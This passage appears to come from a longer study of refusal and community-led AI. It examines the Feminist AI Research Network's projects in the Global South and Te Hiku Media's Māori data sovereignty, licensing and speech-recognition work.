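People with little power suffer most for refusing. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began testing saliva, hair and nails from some asylum seekers, mainly East Africans, to find out whether people who said they were Somali came from Kenya. Geneticists protested that genes do not follow national borders. The agency called the tests voluntary. Under its protocol, however, officials could count a refusal against an applicant's credibility if they had other evidence and the refusal was not the main reason for rejection. Applicants facing deportation were hardly free to refuse, so scientists and refugee advocates had to object on their behalf.

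Benjamin concludes that institutions must protect refusal because vulnerable people can't be expected to sustain it alone. Cifor and colleagues acknowledge in their ninth statement that "not everyone can safely refuse". Abramovich and Ma (2024), in *Evaluating Refusal*, apply Benjamin's argument to generative AI and use the term "coerced choices" for cases where refusing brings a penalty. They want people who evaluate AI systems to consider the decision not to use them, and they take four questions from earlier work by Zong and Matias: whether people can choose freely, when the refusal takes effect, whether it can change anything, and what the person stands to lose. An employee whose manager requires her to use a chatbot would have little freedom to choose and could be penalized for refusing. A union contract that protected her job if she declined would help her more than a statement of her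 rights.

The objection that others will build the system anyway is harder to answer, and Palantir's role in Maven supports it. Refusers can reply that their aim is more limited. The Havasupai wanted their relatives' blood back and got it, whatever other geneticists did. Some artists avoid AI to show solidarity with other artists, which doesn't depend on changing OpenAI's plans. Refusal can also become more effective if enough writers withdraw their work or enough skilled engineers refuse a contract. But these replies are weak when a system could harm people everywhere. If one laboratory's staff refuse to build it and another's agree, the refusers face the same danger as everyone else, and only a rule that binds both laboratories would help.

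People who refuse to take part may also leave design to those who do. At the Kimberley workshop, San council members complained that medicines from their clinic often made people feel worse. They and the geneticists tentatively agreed that a lack of genetic information about the San was partly to blame. Withholding all such data could therefore prolong a harm that the San wanted to end. The feminicide alerts likewise failed groups for whom there were too few articles.

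Taylor and colleagues answer that inclusion is not always beneficial, since face recognition that works better on Black faces may also make police surveillance of Black people more effective. People can also refuse without leaving. Cifor and colleagues promise, in the last of their ten statements, to enter compromised places such as universities and companies to subvert them and open them to others. Some Indigenous technologists go further and build AI under their own protocols. The San councils combined refusal with participation at Kimberley, where they objected to how scientists had treated them and then asked to be trained as geneticists.

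## The Feminist AI Research Network in the Global South

The Feminist AI Research Network (FAIR) funded researchers to build the kinds of AI systems they wanted, while some other feminists had refused to build any. From 2021 to 2024 it supported 18 projects, nearly all of them in the Global South (the countries of Latin America, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Pacific outside the rich industrial world), which its members often call the "Majority World". The projects included software that prepares court rulings for publication and a safety app for women who use public transport in Manila. The network grew out of concern about discrimination in automated decisions, and existential risk played no part in its founding documents.

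### Affirmative action for algorithms

In 2019 Women at the Table, a Geneva organisation that campaigns for gender equality, called for "affirmative action for algorithms" in a declaration it presented at a data-science conference in Zürich. That year it also founded the A+ Alliance with Ciudadanía Inteligente, a Latin American civil-society group. The A+ Alliance's *What is affirmative action for algorithms?* argues that a model trained only to predict past outcomes will predict more of the same, so designers should aim to correct old inequities and not merely avoid repeating them.

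The network's first call for proposals, the A+ Alliance's *Convocatoria de propuestas para la incubación de Inteligencia Artificial Feminista* (2021), listed the choice between revealing and hiding characteristics such as sex as a research topic. This choice would arise, for example, if a ministry trained a program to pick the applicants most likely to finish an engineering degree. If universities admitted few women in the past, the records will include few successful women, and the program may rank new female applicants low. An ordinary fix would give equally qualified men and women the same chance. Affirmative action goes further and reserves extra places for women because earlier policies kept them out. That requires including each applicant's sex in the program's data, which many designers try to avoid.

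The A+ Alliance's *Declaration* (2021) asks public institutions to act first, in programmes that award subsidies or scholarships. It also calls for impact assessments, independent audits, tests before and after release, legal liability, and gender targets in public purchasing. It doesn't specify how large a correction should be or when it should end. The nearest thing to a target is the wish that women's visibility and influence be "proportionate to the population". A scholarship programme could meet that target by choosing only women from rich families.

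Opponents of affirmative action will object that a rejected man is penalized for an injustice he didn't commit. Automation doesn't remove this objection, but it makes the preference easier to inspect because somebody has to write its size into the program. Supporters can answer that using a purely predictive program is also a political choice, because it keeps the old distribution of places.

### From paper to prototype to pilot

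The network began in 2020 with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a state corporation that funds research in developing countries. IDRC's *Advancing research on feminist artificial intelligence to advance gender equality and inclusion* lists the grant as 2 million Canadian dollars over 36 months. Women at the Table led the work with the Costa Rica Institute of Technology, which managed the money. Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok and the American University in Cairo ran the regional hubs.

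Under the 2021 plan, nine teams a year would write a paper, three of them would build a prototype, and one would run a pilot (a trial in real conditions). Each team needed two lead researchers from different disciplines, both living in the Global South. The teams met every two weeks to compare progress. The table shows the plan alongside the results reported in the A+ Alliance's *Incubating Feminist AI 2021-2024*.

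| Stage | Projects planned | Projects reported | Grant per project in the 2021 call (Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 27 | 18 | 8,000 |
| Prototype | 9 | 9 | 75,000 |
| Pilot | 3 | 5 | 50,000 |

The Alliance paid for fewer papers than it had planned but took more of them to the pilot stage. At the advertised rates, the planned projects would have cost 1,041,000 dollars, a little over half of IDRC's grant. The rest had to cover the hubs, coordination and administration. Actual spending may have differed because the Alliance later adjusted the grants to fit each team's work plan. IDRC's project page gives only the total.

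Four of the network's nine prototypes deal with stereotypes or with violence against women. The other five include a tutoring system for community schools in Upper Egypt and a project for women who do online crowd work. None of the nine hands out subsidies, scholarships or places, so the network never tried its founding idea in the form the declaration proposed.

Ten of the 18 projects came from Latin America, five from Asia and two from Egypt. The last, a human-rights toolkit and course, had no single home country. Estrada, Sanabria and colleagues, who managed the grant in Costa Rica, give one reason for the imbalance in *Challenges and results of aiding in the construction of a Feminist AI Research Network*. Laws or policies in some countries of the Middle East and North Africa restricted researchers' participation, and the hub in Cairo replaced the region's first hub, in Jordan. Africa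 south of the Sahara had a separate sister network.

### AymurAI and the court rulings

Argentine courts hold detailed records of violence against women, but researchers can't easily use them because the facts are spread through long rulings full of private information. DataGénero, a feminist organisation that works on gender data, built AymurAI with Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires. The court was an unusually willing partner because it has had an open-data policy since 2016, according to KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm.

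Vergara (2024), in *Latin America in a Glimpse 2024*, explains how AymurAI turns court rulings into data. The user first selects the rulings. AymurAI then applies fixed rules and named entity recognition, which labels words in a text as people, places, dates and so on. It picks out the type of violence, the place, the victim's relationship to the attacker and the judge's decision, among other details. A ruling about a man who threatened his former wife might become a row that reads "threats", "former spouse" and "convicted". A person checks the row before AymurAI adds it to a public dataset. AymurAI also removes identifying details from the ruling so that the court can publish the full text.

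Neither the Alliance nor IDRC gives an error rate in its account of AymurAI, and even a low rate would matter when the tool is used to anonymize rulings. A program that caught 99% of identifying details would miss at least one in about a third of rulings that contained 40, assuming the errors were independent. One missed surname could expose a victim. The human check is therefore essential, and a proper evaluation would measure how many errors remain after it.

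AymurAI has continued beyond its first grant. KTH reports that several criminal courts in Argentina use it, and the McGovern Foundation has paid to extend it to more courts there and in Mexico. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, included it as a case study in a toolkit for judges.

Ivana Feldfeber, who runs DataGénero, hopes the data will show patterns of violence that can lead to feminicide. Vergara notes, however, that women in the region rarely file charges, so rulings cover a small and probably unrepresentative part of the violence. The activists who look for feminicides in the news similarly miss deaths that journalists don't report. AymurAI's data are better suited to studying the courts, for example whether judges treat threats by a husband more leniently than threats by a stranger.

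AymurAI does not use a large language model. A court that used a company's online model for the same job would have to send the company the names it wanted to protect. Running an open model on the court's own computers would avoid this but would require more hardware and maintenance.

### EDIA and the stereotypes in language models

Laura Alonso Alemany and Luciana Benotti, computer scientists in Córdoba, and Beatriz Busaniche of the digital-rights organisation Fundación Vía Libre built EDIA, a web-based tool for testing AI for bias. Its Spanish initials stand for stereotypes and discrimination in artificial intelligence. They built it because existing tests required programming skills, so the people who knew most about discrimination couldn't use them.

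One part of EDIA examines word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together. A user can check whether "nurse" lies closer to "woman" than to "man". Another part lets the user enter a pair of sentences, such as "birth control is a women's issue" and "birth control is a men's issue", and shows which one a language model assigns a higher probability. This test is based on the assumption that an impartial model would assign both the same probability. During the prototype stage, the team added comparisons that combine characteristics, such as gender (female or male) and body size (fat or thin), which can reveal intersectional bias.

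In the sentence test, a model may give the first sentence a higher probability only because more people have written something like it. Developers also train chatbots to avoid offensive answers, whatever the underlying probabilities. The test is therefore a more reliable measure of what a model has learned than of how a chatbot will treat people. Outsiders can't run it on a closed model unless the owner reveals the probabilities.

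For the pilot, Vía Libre taught high-school teachers to use EDIA with their classes. It planned for 500 teachers, but according to the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology, 700 enrolled, 370 started and 260 finished. In *HESEIA* (2025), Ivetta and nine co-authors describe the resulting dataset of 46,499 sentences, which involved 5,370 students from 189 schools. Students wrote stereotypes connected with their school subjects, and their teachers checked them. A music class contributed the stereotype that cuarteto, a popular dance music from Córdoba, is for uneducated people, which an American test of racial and gender bias would be unlikely to include.

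Ivetta and colleagues found that their dataset contained more stereotypes that language models failed to recognise than earlier datasets did. This is the best test result from the network's pilots, because it shows that local knowledge uncovered faults other tests had missed. The result applies to the models available in 2025. A developer could now train a model on the published sentences and improve its score without making it fairer in other ways.

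Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) continued this work on a larger scale in *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, collecting stereotypes from 15 Latin American countries through local partners. Two of the researchers work at Google. If Google tests its models on the data, the project could affect far more people than a classroom tool. But Vía Libre would then be evaluating the products of a company it collaborates with.

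### Other prototypes

A team led by the philosopher Hazel Biana at De La Salle University developed SafeHER, the Manila app. At least 80% of women who use the city's transport report harassment or sexual assault, according to IDRC's *Feminist AI Research Network*. Biana found that most safety apps told women to stay alert or carry weapons. SafeHER can send an emergency alert, share a woman's location, detect a scream and help her find other women travelling alone. A man who registered under a false name could also use the last function to find these women, so the app needs a reliable way to check users' identities.

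The team ran simulations with the Manila police, and the university plans to offer the app to its female students. A simulation can show that an alert reaches a police station, but to find out whether the app prevents assaults, the team would have to compare women who use it with similar women who don't, and follow both groups for months.

In Chile, the foundation Datos Protegidos and a gender-statistics group made SOF+IA, a chatbot for women facing abuse on social media. It explains how to report an attack to the platform, suggests ways to stay safe and helps the user judge whether she can go to the police. She can also download the conversation as a record. The Alliance counts SOF+IA among its five pilots, but in late 2024 its developers still called it a prototype and were testing it with small groups. The team had never had more than five people. Their caution made sense, since bad advice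 could put a user in more danger.

Two Latin American organisations, Técnicas Rudas and Diversa Studio, used satellite images to study water on Yaqui land in northern Mexico and found a marked decline over a decade. Mayeli Sánchez of Técnicas Rudas said the Yaqui didn't need anyone to confirm what they already knew, but could take the figures to the authorities. Her organisation had wanted to employ someone full time to work on AI but couldn't afford to.

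Coding Rights, a Brazilian feminist organisation, questions the pace of such work in a paper it contributed. Its founder, Joana Varon, and the Chilean artist Lucía Egaña compare good technology to compost, which needs time, and their prototype is a community garden. They contrast this "slow knowledge" with the speed and efficiency that AI companies advertise. FAIR's timetable allowed six months for each stage, and the Alliance itself calls it compressed.

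### Dependence on northern funders

The network describes algorithmic bias as something the North creates and the South receives, yet nearly all its money came from the North. After IDRC's grant, AymurAI continued with help from the McGovern Foundation and EDIA with an award from Mozilla, both American funders. There is little sign that these funders dictated the topics. The Alliance says researchers could change their methods as they went. The Alliance and the hub leaders decided on activities and budgets in weekly meetings.

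The dependence is clearer in the accounts. IDRC required a budget in Costa Rican colones but sent Canadian dollars, and most payments went out in US dollars. Estrada and colleagues report that IDRC then changed its instructions on exchange rates, so the managers had to recalculate three years of transactions. IDRC also held back the last 15% of the budget until it had approved the final financial report. The managers had already committed that money, so they had to take out a loan. They now advise similar projects to keep a reserve of at least 10%, though 10% wouldn't have covered the amount IDRC held back. Some delays came from the university in Costa Rica, which changed its leadership three times in two years and could sign contracts only in Spanish.

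A funder can also shift its support to another region. The A+ Alliance now writes about FAIR in the past tense, and FAIR's successor, the Gender & AI Innovation Collective, works with women's rights organisations in Africa. According to the Alliance's *Our Impact*, the Collective runs in three cohorts from February 2026 to June 2027, funded by IDRC and the British foreign ministry. It begins to fill the gap FAIR left in Africa, but a team in Chile or Thailand has to find funding elsewhere.

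In Asia, the Indian non-profit IT for Change supports the Inclusive AI Research Network as a knowledge hub. IT for Change's *Building Feminist AI Futures in South and Southeast Asia* describes a programme for the region with three parts: a laboratory that helps teams build prototypes, an observatory that gathers evidence for regulation, and an exchange that brings the two groups together. The observatory is the more important addition because FAIR concentrated on building, and while a tool such as EDIA can reveal a stereotype, a regulator has to decide what the company must do about it.

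### Few outside evaluations

Most of what is known about FAIR's results comes from the Alliance, its funder and the teams. IDRC's project page lists one document as an evaluation, but it is a final report by Paola Ricaurte Quijano, who led the Latin American hub. Estrada and colleagues are frank about the network's failings, but they managed its money and write mainly about administration. Prizes and peer-reviewed articles show that other specialists valued the work, but not that it made courts more open or commuters safer.

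The Alliance also claims that the measures in its declaration, such as impact assessments and gender targets in purchasing, have moved "toward standard practice". The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) is less encouraging. It found that 55 countries had frameworks on gender and AI, 29 of them new since the first edition, but only 24 countries showed evidence of putting them into effect. Governments have become more interested in the subject, but these figures do not show how much of that interest is due to the Alliance.

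### No position on catastrophic risk

The declaration, the 2021 call for proposals and the network's summary of its results do not mention extinction, loss of control or any other catastrophic risk from AI. The preamble to the declaration, in a copy published by the A+ Alliance (2025), does call for new norms "for the century beyond", but its subjects are equality, democracy and old prejudices that might become fixed in public institutions.

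Some participants have been more outspoken. In a report for Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation that received a FAIR grant, Vergara complains of "sensationalist headlines" that compare AI to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The network as a whole never argued for or against this view, probably because IDRC had paid for research on social problems that women and marginalised communities already faced.

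Like Klein and D'Ignazio's demand for tests before release, the declaration's calls for independent audits and legal liability would also apply to highly capable future systems, but the prototypes would contribute little to an audit of such a system. EDIA can show that a model associates poverty with ignorance, but checking whether the model would deceive its operators requires different tests, which FAIR didn't fund.

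## Te Hiku Media and Indigenous data sovereignty

Like the teams in the Feminist AI Research Network, Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster whose work Gebru admires, chooses what to build. It also decides who may use the recordings used to train its tools. It bases this on Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands, languages and knowledge. Data sovereignty ordinarily means that data fall under the laws of the country that holds them. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) explains that Indigenous data sovereignty would instead apply the laws of the people the data concern. A recording of a Māori elder would then come under Māori custom wherever a company stored it.

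### The declaration, OCAP and CARE

Internationally, the claim to Indigenous data sovereignty rests on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007. Te Hiku's account of its work, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), relies on Article 31, under which Indigenous peoples may "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, including oral traditions. Other articles call for free, prior and informed consent, for example before a government approves a mine on Indigenous land. A company that applied this standard to speech data would tell a people what it planned to train, ask before it collected anything, and accept a refusal. The declaration does not bind states as a treaty would. New Zealand voted against it and endorsed it only in 2010.

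First Nations in Canada had already set out the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in the late 1990s. Possession goes beyond access, because a university that lets a First Nation read the results of a health survey still has the files and could lose them or pass them on.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) followed in 2019. In *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) credit them to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which wanted to fill gaps in existing data standards. Under FAIR, the best-known of those standards, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four requirements without benefiting the people it describes. The two standards are compatible because FAIR requires clear conditions of access, not open data. For example, a closed archive with a public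 catalogue could satisfy both.

Māori algorithmic sovereignty applies Māori data sovereignty principles to algorithms in use. If a ministry used a program to decide which families its social workers should visit, Māori could ask for a say in the program itself, even if little of its training data came from them.

### Collective authority and open licences

Privacy law mostly protects individuals. Kukutai (2024) points out in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that technology companies can draw conclusions about whole groups, and that New Zealand's Privacy Act recognises no collective right to privacy. A Māori woman who sends her saliva to a genealogy company also reveals information about her cousins, who have not consented. The 2010 study of Khoisan genomes had the same problem.

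Online platforms further weaken individual consent. According to *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, people who upload material to Google's services give the company the right to create derivative works from it, which may include training a model. A grandson who posts a recording of his grandfather speaking could thus license knowledge that the whole tribe regards as its own. Collective authority also has a drawback, because it lets a group overrule a member who wants everyone to hear her recordings.

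Data sovereignty also involves access to data. New Zealand's 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori, and Kukutai says tribes long struggled to obtain the government data they needed for their own decisions. The Te Whata platform now supplies some of it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, tribes used vaccination rates from the platform to choose which neighbourhoods to visit.

Open licences let anyone reuse a work, sometimes requiring only that they give credit. Keoni Mahelona (2022), Te Hiku's chief technology officer, objects in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that "Open doesn't always work for us", arguing that privileged groups may gain more from public goods. He compares putting Indigenous speech into Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recordings, with putting Indigenous artefacts into museums in the eighteenth century. Open licences are also hard to revoke. Creative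 Commons describes its own as irrevocable, so a tribe that regretted using one could not withdraw permission from people already using the recordings.

Te Hiku has itself benefited from open software, using Mozilla's to build its first speech recogniser and a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA for later versions. Te Hiku can fairly argue that programmers wrote this software for others to reuse, while elders gave radio interviews to their own people. That argument is convincing for the recordings, but less so for the models and tests Te Hiku makes from them.

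### From a radio archive to a speech recogniser

Te Hiku began in 1990 as the radio station of five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, and it has recorded fluent speakers ever since. In 2013 it met with elders, who agreed that it should put its archive online. This mattered because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region. The archive holds about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some of them born in the late nineteenth century. Transcribing it by hand took too long, so Te Hiku decided to train computers to transcribe Māori.

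A speech recogniser learns from audio paired with the exact words spoken. In 2018, with government funding, Te Hiku ran the Kōrero Māori campaign, in which volunteers read phrases aloud. Since the phrases were known in advance, nobody had to transcribe the recordings. Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days, producing over 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku attributes this success partly to the trust it had built as a broadcaster, which a foreign company could not easily copy.

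The current speech recogniser is small: its design has 120 million parameters, according to Duncan, Leoni and colleagues in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, compared with 1.55 billion for the largest versions of OpenAI's Whisper. Te Hiku trained the recogniser on eight NVIDIA processors in what Mahelona called a "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling building".

### Who measured the 92 per cent

The often-repeated claim that Te Hiku's recogniser is 92% accurate comes from Lee's article on NVIDIA's blog. Lee also gives a figure of 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, but does not say who measured either figure or on which recordings. NVIDIA had an interest in a success story about its products.

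Te Hiku's own papers are more informative. They report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. The rate fell from 27% to 10%. The lower figure is close to the one NVIDIA published, but Te Hiku ran the test itself, on a collection called Te Taumata that it does not release.

Te Taumata contains 89,277 words from 37 speakers. Its most important part is speech from four native speakers born before 1930, because Te Hiku wants to restore the sound of people who grew up with little English at home. Other parts cover younger speakers, New Zealand English, and conversations that switch between Māori and English. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the collection favours northern Māori. It also comes from the same archive as much of the training data, which could give Te Hiku's model an advantage over its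 competitors.

Duncan and colleagues had good reasons not to rely on FLEURS, a public test that covers about 100 languages. Its Māori section consists of translated Wikipedia sentences read by four people, two of whom pronounce Māori poorly. One sentence describes heavy traffic using *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. As Te Hiku's model got better at transcribing its oldest speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS is unsuitable. It may also mean that the model had become specialised and was losing accuracy on other kinds of speech.

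A low error rate can hide serious mistakes, even on a good test. In the far north, people often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) describe a new model that made fewer errors overall but transcribed *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the model to write every "h" sound as "h". Te Hiku's language specialists refused to release the model. The team then fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours from the 2018 campaign and more than 500 hours of synthetic mixed speech. A company serving a hundred languages would probably have released the model because its error rate was lower.

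### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of its data, not the owner. Kaitiakitanga, the Māori concept of guardianship, includes duties to later generations. Te Hiku has named its licence after this concept, and the licence has several versions. The table combines the terms in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* and the licences for two of its apps. It also includes Kukutai's account of the forbidden uses. The API is a connection that lets other people's software use Te Hiku's tools.

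| What the licence covers | Who is the guardian | What it allows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language archive and data | Te Hiku, on behalf of the people recorded | Uses that Te Hiku approves under Māori custom, with benefits returning to the source | Open release |
| The Papa Reo API | Te Hiku for the tools; users for the data they submit | Uses in line with Māori customs and values | Surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building Māori language collections |
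| Kaituhi, a transcription service | Te Hiku for the service; users for their recordings | Transcription, and sharing within the user's organisation | Building Māori datasets or language models |
| Rongo, a pronunciation app | Te Hiku, including for recordings that users share | Improving Te Hiku's services and models | Uses that conflict with the licence's values or do not serve the language |

Te Hiku's API licence opens by granting access only to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. It also explains why Te Hiku does not publish everything. In Te Hiku's view, most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public tools and data, so open access would allow others "to colonise" them again by digital means. The next clause keeps guardianship of the tools with Te Hiku and lists forbidden uses. Users must first sign a legally binding agreement to avoid those uses.

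A further clause keeps users as guardians of their own data. If a school sends recordings of its pupils through the API, for example, the school remains the guardian of those recordings and decides whether Te Hiku may learn from them. With Rongo, by contrast, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of what learners record. Te Hiku's guardianship is easier to justify for a learner practising vowels than for an elder telling a family story.

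Te Hiku decides who gets access and gives priority to Indigenous communities and to people who support them in reviving a language, according to its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*. The terms in these documents include no outside appeal for applicants it rejects. Te Hiku also calls the text a "living license" that it will change as needed. This lets it respond to new technology, but a small company that builds a product on the API has to trust that Te Hiku will not change the terms to the company's disadvantage.

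A New Zealand government laboratory made the licence its default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The laboratory writes the terms into the images and reports themselves so that the terms are not lost when someone copies a file.

### The dispute over Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reported that the company had trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. That is more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in 2018. The real amount of Māori may be smaller. OpenAI's researchers admitted that most of their supposed Welsh translation data was English that software had mislabelled. Outsiders cannot check the Māori hours because OpenAI has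 not released the audio.

Te Hiku's staff replied in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They granted that a single model able to transcribe many languages was "ground-breaking". They objected by asking questions that better transcription would not answer. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) quotes, they asked where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make a new work from the data and publish the result.

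In the thread *Māori language governance & removal* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell then proposed that the model's makers consult Māori and retrain Whisper without the language. Another participant answered that only OpenAI had the data and could retrain the model, and he suggested blocking Māori as an output language. That setting would affect only the copy of whoever applied it, and the model would keep whatever it had learned. Mahelona said that Te Hiku wanted to know what data OpenAI had used and how the company had obtained it, but did not want access to the data.

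Because OpenAI published Whisper's parameters, anyone can adapt the model. The developer of *Whisper Small Maori* trained a small version further on the Māori part of FLEURS and reported a word error rate of 30.5%. This rate can't be compared with Te Hiku's 10%, which comes from a different test. But the adaptation shows how little OpenAI could do to recall the model if it changed its mind.

Commercial models have improved greatly since then. ChatGPT and Claude now answer questions in fluent standard Māori, the form used in schools and on national television. Te Hiku's published comparison of its speech recognition with Whisper and Meta's multilingual model ends in May 2024, so it does not cover the products of 2026. To rank current systems fairly, Te Hiku would have to run them on Te Taumata or let someone else do so. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to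 the test* (2024) announced a similar project to compare automatic transcripts of archive recordings with human ones. Large companies have probably come closest to Te Hiku in standard Māori, while a local archive should still help most with regional speech from the 1920s.

### A synthetic voice for Waikato and Maniapoto

Te Hiku has also made a synthetic voice that speaks northern Māori. Researchers further south asked what the Waikato or Maniapoto tribes should do if they wanted their own. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) describes the result, a text-to-speech model that master's student Kingsley Eng built under Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist with ties to both tribes. Keegan thinks young people connect more strongly with the language when they hear their own dialect.

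The team recorded Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, reading thousands of sentences. Cleaning the recordings left 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech. Before training, the team converted the text into a description of its sounds, which helped the model learn Māori pronunciation. They chose a design that can run offline on an ordinary computer. The synthetic voice had a word error rate of 6.78%, used here as a measure of intelligibility. In a listening test, 68 fluent speakers told the real voice from the synthetic one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common options. Some listeners were Katipa's relatives, so strangers might have found the voices harder to tell apart.

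Under ordinary intellectual-property rules, the voice belongs to Katipa. Keegan says that in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, because she inherited the language from her ancestors and protects it for her grandchildren. He has not released the model publicly. By May 2026 he was discussing guardianship with Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. A local company donated a year of hosting, after which the tribes or the university will have to find someone to pay for it.

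Google funded part of the work with an unconditional gift and took no share of ownership. Keegan was grateful, but said that Māori "can't rely on a large international company to come and save our language". Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026) reported that copyright in Māori voices and control of the data remained central concerns. The main funder of Te Hiku's recogniser was the New Zealand government, which has its own history of suppressing the language. Both projects depend on outside funding but kept control of what they made.

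### Enforcement, authority and the cost of closed data

Te Hiku's licence does not bind companies that scrape the web without signing it. Te Hiku could try to sue OpenAI for infringing copyright in its broadcasts, but it would first have to show that the company had used particular recordings. Public disclosure of training data, which Gebru and her co-authors demanded in 2023, would help Te Hiku more than another clause in its licence. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and Kukutai concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence against misuse.

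Azin and colleagues mention one case in which a community could at least identify who held its data. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which covers a family of Indigenous languages in North America, demanded that AI repositories delete data taken without permission. But deleting data doesn't undo any training already done on it, so keeping recordings off public platforms protects them better.

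It is just as difficult to say who speaks for Māori. New Zealand has more than 100 tribes, each with its own dialect and knowledge, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Te Hiku is accountable to five of them, but its 2018 campaign collected speech from around the country. It is not obvious why a northern organisation should decide how a Waikato volunteer's recording is used, other than that she chose to contribute it. Authority may also lie below the level of the tribe. The research programme Tikanga in Technology has studied data privacy from the viewpoint of Ngāti Tiipa, one of 33 tribes and sub-tribes in the Waikato confederation.

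Some Māori critics think the debate borrows too much from European law. Taiuru (2021), in *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, argues that the debate has ignored traditional Māori models of property, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's. Having several licences would suit a people with many centres of authority, but it would also make it harder to combine recordings from different tribes. A single tribe may have too few recordings to train a speech recogniser.

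The ban on building Māori datasets could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. If another tribe used Kaituhi to transcribe its own archive, it would remain the guardian of its recordings, but Te Hiku Media's terms, read literally, would bar it from training its own model on the transcripts. Te Hiku says that it shares tools and tests with other people working on Māori speech recognition, and it could give permission, but the other tribe would still have to ask.

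Closed data mainly restrict people who respect the licence. A student in Wellington will ask for permission and may have to wait, while a large company can train on whatever Māori-language material it finds online. Supporters of the restrictions can reply that opening the archive would give the company better data and leave Te Hiku with nothing to bargain with. They are probably right about the elders' recordings. The case for withholding the Te Taumata test is weaker, since outsiders cannot check Te Hiku's results without it. Te Hiku could let a trusted university run models on the test without publishing it, which would also keep developers from training on the answers.

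### Data control and the most capable models

Māori-language recordings made up about 0.2% of Whisper's training audio. If OpenAI had left them out, Whisper would have been worse at Māori and about as good at everything else. Similarly, recordings from Kaitaia contribute almost nothing to a general model's ability to write software or plan a cyberattack. A people that withholds its data may influence how well a model speaks its language, but not whether a laboratory trains the model or how dangerous the model becomes.

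Te Hiku's licences and its account of its work do not mention extinction or loss of control, and nothing in them suggests that Te Hiku left those risks out to make a point. Māori algorithmic sovereignty could reach further, because it concerns how organisations use a system as well as the data it was trained on. The 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over their treasures, which many now take to include data. This gives Māori a basis for demanding a say when a New Zealand agency buys a foreign model, but no similar basis for making demands of a laboratory in California.

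Keegan hopes to build a full language model for each tribe next. Eight hours of speech were enough to build a voice, but a language model needs far more text than any single tribe is likely to have. His team would probably have to start from a large company's open model, which may have been trained partly on Māori text without permission.

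## Indigenous protocols for AI and the Abundant Intelligences programme

Te Hiku Media's licences govern who may use a recording or a speech tool. Another group of Indigenous scholars and artists began by asking what kind of relationship people should have with an AI system. Their work grew from a short essay in 2018 into a research programme with almost 23 million Canadian dollars in funding, about eleven times what IDRC gave the Feminist AI Research Network.

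*Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) answered a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted technology to serve human flourishing. Lewis and his colleagues objected that Ito still put humans at the centre. Many Indigenous peoples count animals, plants, rocks and wind among their relations, and the essay asked whether AI systems should be counted too. Its four authors feared that people would otherwise treat intelligent machines as slaves. They didn't claim that the machines of 2018 were conscious. They wrote that their own peoples had once been declared non-human by scientists and preachers, and that treating humanlike beings as slaves degrades even the master, a concern that holds whether or not a machine can feel anything.

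### Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota ideas of kinship

Three of the essay's authors each wrote from one tradition, and none claimed to speak for a whole people, so the essay contains no single Indigenous theory of AI.

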